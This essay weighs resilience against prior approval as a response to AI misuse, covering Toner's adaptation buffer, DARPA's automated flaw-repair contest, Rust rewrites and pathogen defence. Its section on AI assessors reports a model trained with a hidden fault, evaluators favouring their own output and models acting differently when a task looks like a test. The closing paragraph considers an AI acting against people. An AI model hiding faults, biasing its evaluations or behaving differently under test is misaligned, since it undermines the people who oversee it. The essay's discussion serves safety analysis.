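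Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defence against phishing is to filter emails, not to restrict the software that writes them. Critics think this approach underestimates future AI. The writer Scott Alexander, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that such defences suit an early stage, while AI is still about as capable as people. He compares a superintelligent attacker to a foreign intelligence agency, which a spam filter wouldn't stop. He also objects to discounting risks because they are speculative. Many people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic on similar grounds in early March 2020.

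*AI is not normal technology* points to biological weapons, which AI could make easier to produce even if it never acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that defences against ordinary bioterrorism would work equally well against attackers who use AI. That may be true of each attack, but AI could also increase the number of attacks. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with five attempts and about 40% with fifty. Even so, *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the case for resilience may survive its criticisms, and a more dangerous technology does not seem to call for weaker defences.

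### Using the adaptation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a compromise between restricting AI permanently and letting it spread at once. She observes that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Terrorists who want help with a pathogen need only a fixed level, which may require a world-class computing centre at first but only a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

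Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and wants defenders to use it to prepare. They could help power companies rework their security, plan how to recover from a major cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, and develop antivirals that work against many diseases.

Suppose a new AI ability appears in month 0 and becomes widespread in month *w*. Defenders start work in month *s* and take *r* months to finish their repairs. People are then exposed for *s* + *r* − *w* months, or not at all if that number is zero or less. In the table, *w* is 8 unless a limit on access changes it.

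| Situation | Ability spreads | Repairs finished | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-month repair, started at once | Month 8 | Month 6 | 0 |
| 12-month repair, started at once | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 |
| 6-month repair, started in month 3 | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 |
| 12-month repair, with a limit that delays the spread by 5 months | Month 13 | Month 12 | 0 |
| 6-month repair, with a limit that delays the spread by 2 months but keeps the best tools from repairers, who take 11 months | Month 10 | Month 11 | 1 |

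A temporary limit on access therefore helps only if it lengthens the window or speeds up repairs. It achieves nothing if a rival releases an equally capable model in month 8 anyway, and it does harm if it slows defenders more than attackers. Developers can try to both lengthen the window and speed up repairs by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Better forecasts help too. If defenders can predict an ability four months before it appears, *s* is −4 and even the 12-month repair finishes on time. In 2025, Toner thought forecasts were already clear enough for defenders to start preparing for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

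The window for AI seems to be short. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Toner admits her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also doesn't claim the strategy would protect people from an AI system that itself tried to take control.

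### Can AI speed up repair?

If AI makes attacks easier, it might also help defenders work faster. The best public test of this is a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers hid flaws in real open-source programs, so they could count how many the systems missed.

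DARPA announced that the seven teams in the 2025 final round found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, compared with 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. These percentages match ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, which reports 54 flaws found and 43 patched in 63 challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%. On either count, the teams together patched about four-fifths of the flaws they found.

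A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The $152 figure counts every successful submission, so a flaw found by several teams could be counted more than once. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found, excluding the cost of building their systems. This is still cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars to report one.

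The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C programs. The numbers are small, and AI has improved a great deal since, but the results suggest that planted flaws were easier to repair than real ones.

After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important open-source software, and tracked how they worked with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All seven also agreed to release their tools for free, the site reported at the time of the final. Attackers can also use the part of these tools that finds flaws, but the part that writes patches mostly helps defenders.

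Writing patches faster shortens only one part of a repair. Suppose the 12-month repair in the table consists of three months of writing patches and nine of testing and installing them. If AI wrote the patches instantly, the repair would still take nine months, one month longer than the window. Defenders would also have to speed up installation, for example by using automatic updates or paying for technicians at small hospitals.

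### What a rewrite in Rust removes

AI can also prevent flaws by rewriting old programs in safer languages. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months.

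Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many memory errors, such as reading data that the program has already discarded. Attackers often exploit such errors to take over a machine. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24%, as its engineers wrote more of their new code in safer languages. Ruling out these flaws in the compiler shrinks the threat surface directly, because nobody has to find and assess them.

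Rewriting a program in Rust does not remove mistakes in its logic. If the original doesn't check a password, a faithful translation won't either. One of the worst flaws of recent years was found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging tool. Log4j is written in Java, which, like Rust, prevents most memory errors. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks, and any new code can contain new mistakes.

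Rewriting at this speed creates work for assessors. A person carefully reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 167 working days to review 535,000 lines. Nobody will do that after an 11-day rewrite, so engineers have to rely on automated tests and increasingly on AI reviewers.

### Trusting an AI assessor

AI already does much of the testing of other AI. Anthropic's free tool Petri, released in 2025, uses one model to play the user in invented situations and another to score how the tested model behaves. Such tools can hold thousands of conversations that human testers would never have time for, which helps detect rare failures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI improve both deception and its detection, and that defenders have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internal workings.

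A fast AI assessor can still miss a lot. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave an AI investigator a model they had trained to have a hidden fault. The investigator found the underlying cause in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined findings from many investigations. Newer models presumably do better. Assessors can also be biased. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to score their own writing above texts that people judged equally good. And an assessor trained much like the model it examines may have the same blind spots.

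People can check an AI assessor by rechecking a sample of its verdicts, but a sample can miss rare mistakes. Suppose the assessor approves 10,000 products, and experts recheck 300 at random and find no mistakes. The assessor could still have wrongly approved up to about 1% of the products, or 100 of them. That may be acceptable for minor hazards, but not for catastrophic ones. Experts can also give the assessor cases with known answers, as DARPA did with its planted flaws. But the assessor might take more care with those cases if it recognised them, just as models behave differently when a task looks like a test.

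The problem is much smaller when people can check the result without trusting the assessor. If an AI system reports a software flaw and supplies an attack that exploits it, a maintainer can run the attack before and after installing a patch. No equally simple check can confirm that a model will never help someone make a weapon. AI can therefore raise assessment capacity fastest for hazards like software flaws, but can raise it much less for the hazards a gatekeeper of AI models would most want to judge.

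### Software and pathogens

Software and biology differ in almost everything that determines whether defenders can keep up.

| | Software flaws | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | Close to nothing once somebody has written it, because others can copy it | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Speed of repair | Minutes to weeks to write a patch, and days to years to install it everywhere | About 11 months to the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines, and roughly another year to reach half the world's people |
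| Reversibility | Operators can restore many systems from backups, but stolen secrets stay stolen | Deaths are permanent, and the disease may keep circulating |

Biology is easier to defend in only one respect, which is that attacks are harder to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed in its attempts to use biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise these practical obstacles and want governments to strengthen them by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. But the obstacles are smaller for experts. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000. Skill seems to be a bigger barrier than money, and AI might supply some of it.

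Software defenders can run an attacker's tools on their own code and fix the flaws they find before anyone attacks. Biological weaknesses are harder to fix. Scientists who discover that people have no immunity to a possible virus would have to develop a vaccine and persuade people to take it, even though the disease might never appear. General defences such as cleaner air are more promising because they don't depend on guessing which pathogen will come. But they would take years to install, and AI will probably leave much less time than that.

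### Where a gate is still needed

Stronger defences can probably replace prior approval for most software. Attacks are frequent, each usually does limited damage, and defenders learn from the ones that succeed. The same applies to most phishing and fraud. Power grids and hospitals are harder cases, because an attack on them can kill people and their operators install patches slowly. Briefly limiting access to a new AI model could be worthwhile in these cases, if the operators received the tools and money to strengthen their defences in the meantime.

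Defences against pathogens that could cause a pandemic cannot rely on learning from mistakes, because a single failure would do too much harm. But prior approval need not apply to the AI model. A company that checks a DNA order before filling it is also requiring prior approval, whichever model the customer used. The advocates of resilience therefore accept some prior approval, and disagree with the advocates of central gatekeeping mainly about where to require it. Checking DNA orders restricts far fewer people than licensing every powerful model, but it protects the public only if every supplier takes part.

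Stronger defences would have the most trouble with an AI system that might act against people by itself. It could look for weaknesses in many defences at once, and there may be no later step, such as ordering DNA, where someone could reliably stop it. Prior approval could help more here than anywhere else in AI, but it would depend on tests that still can't show a model is safe.
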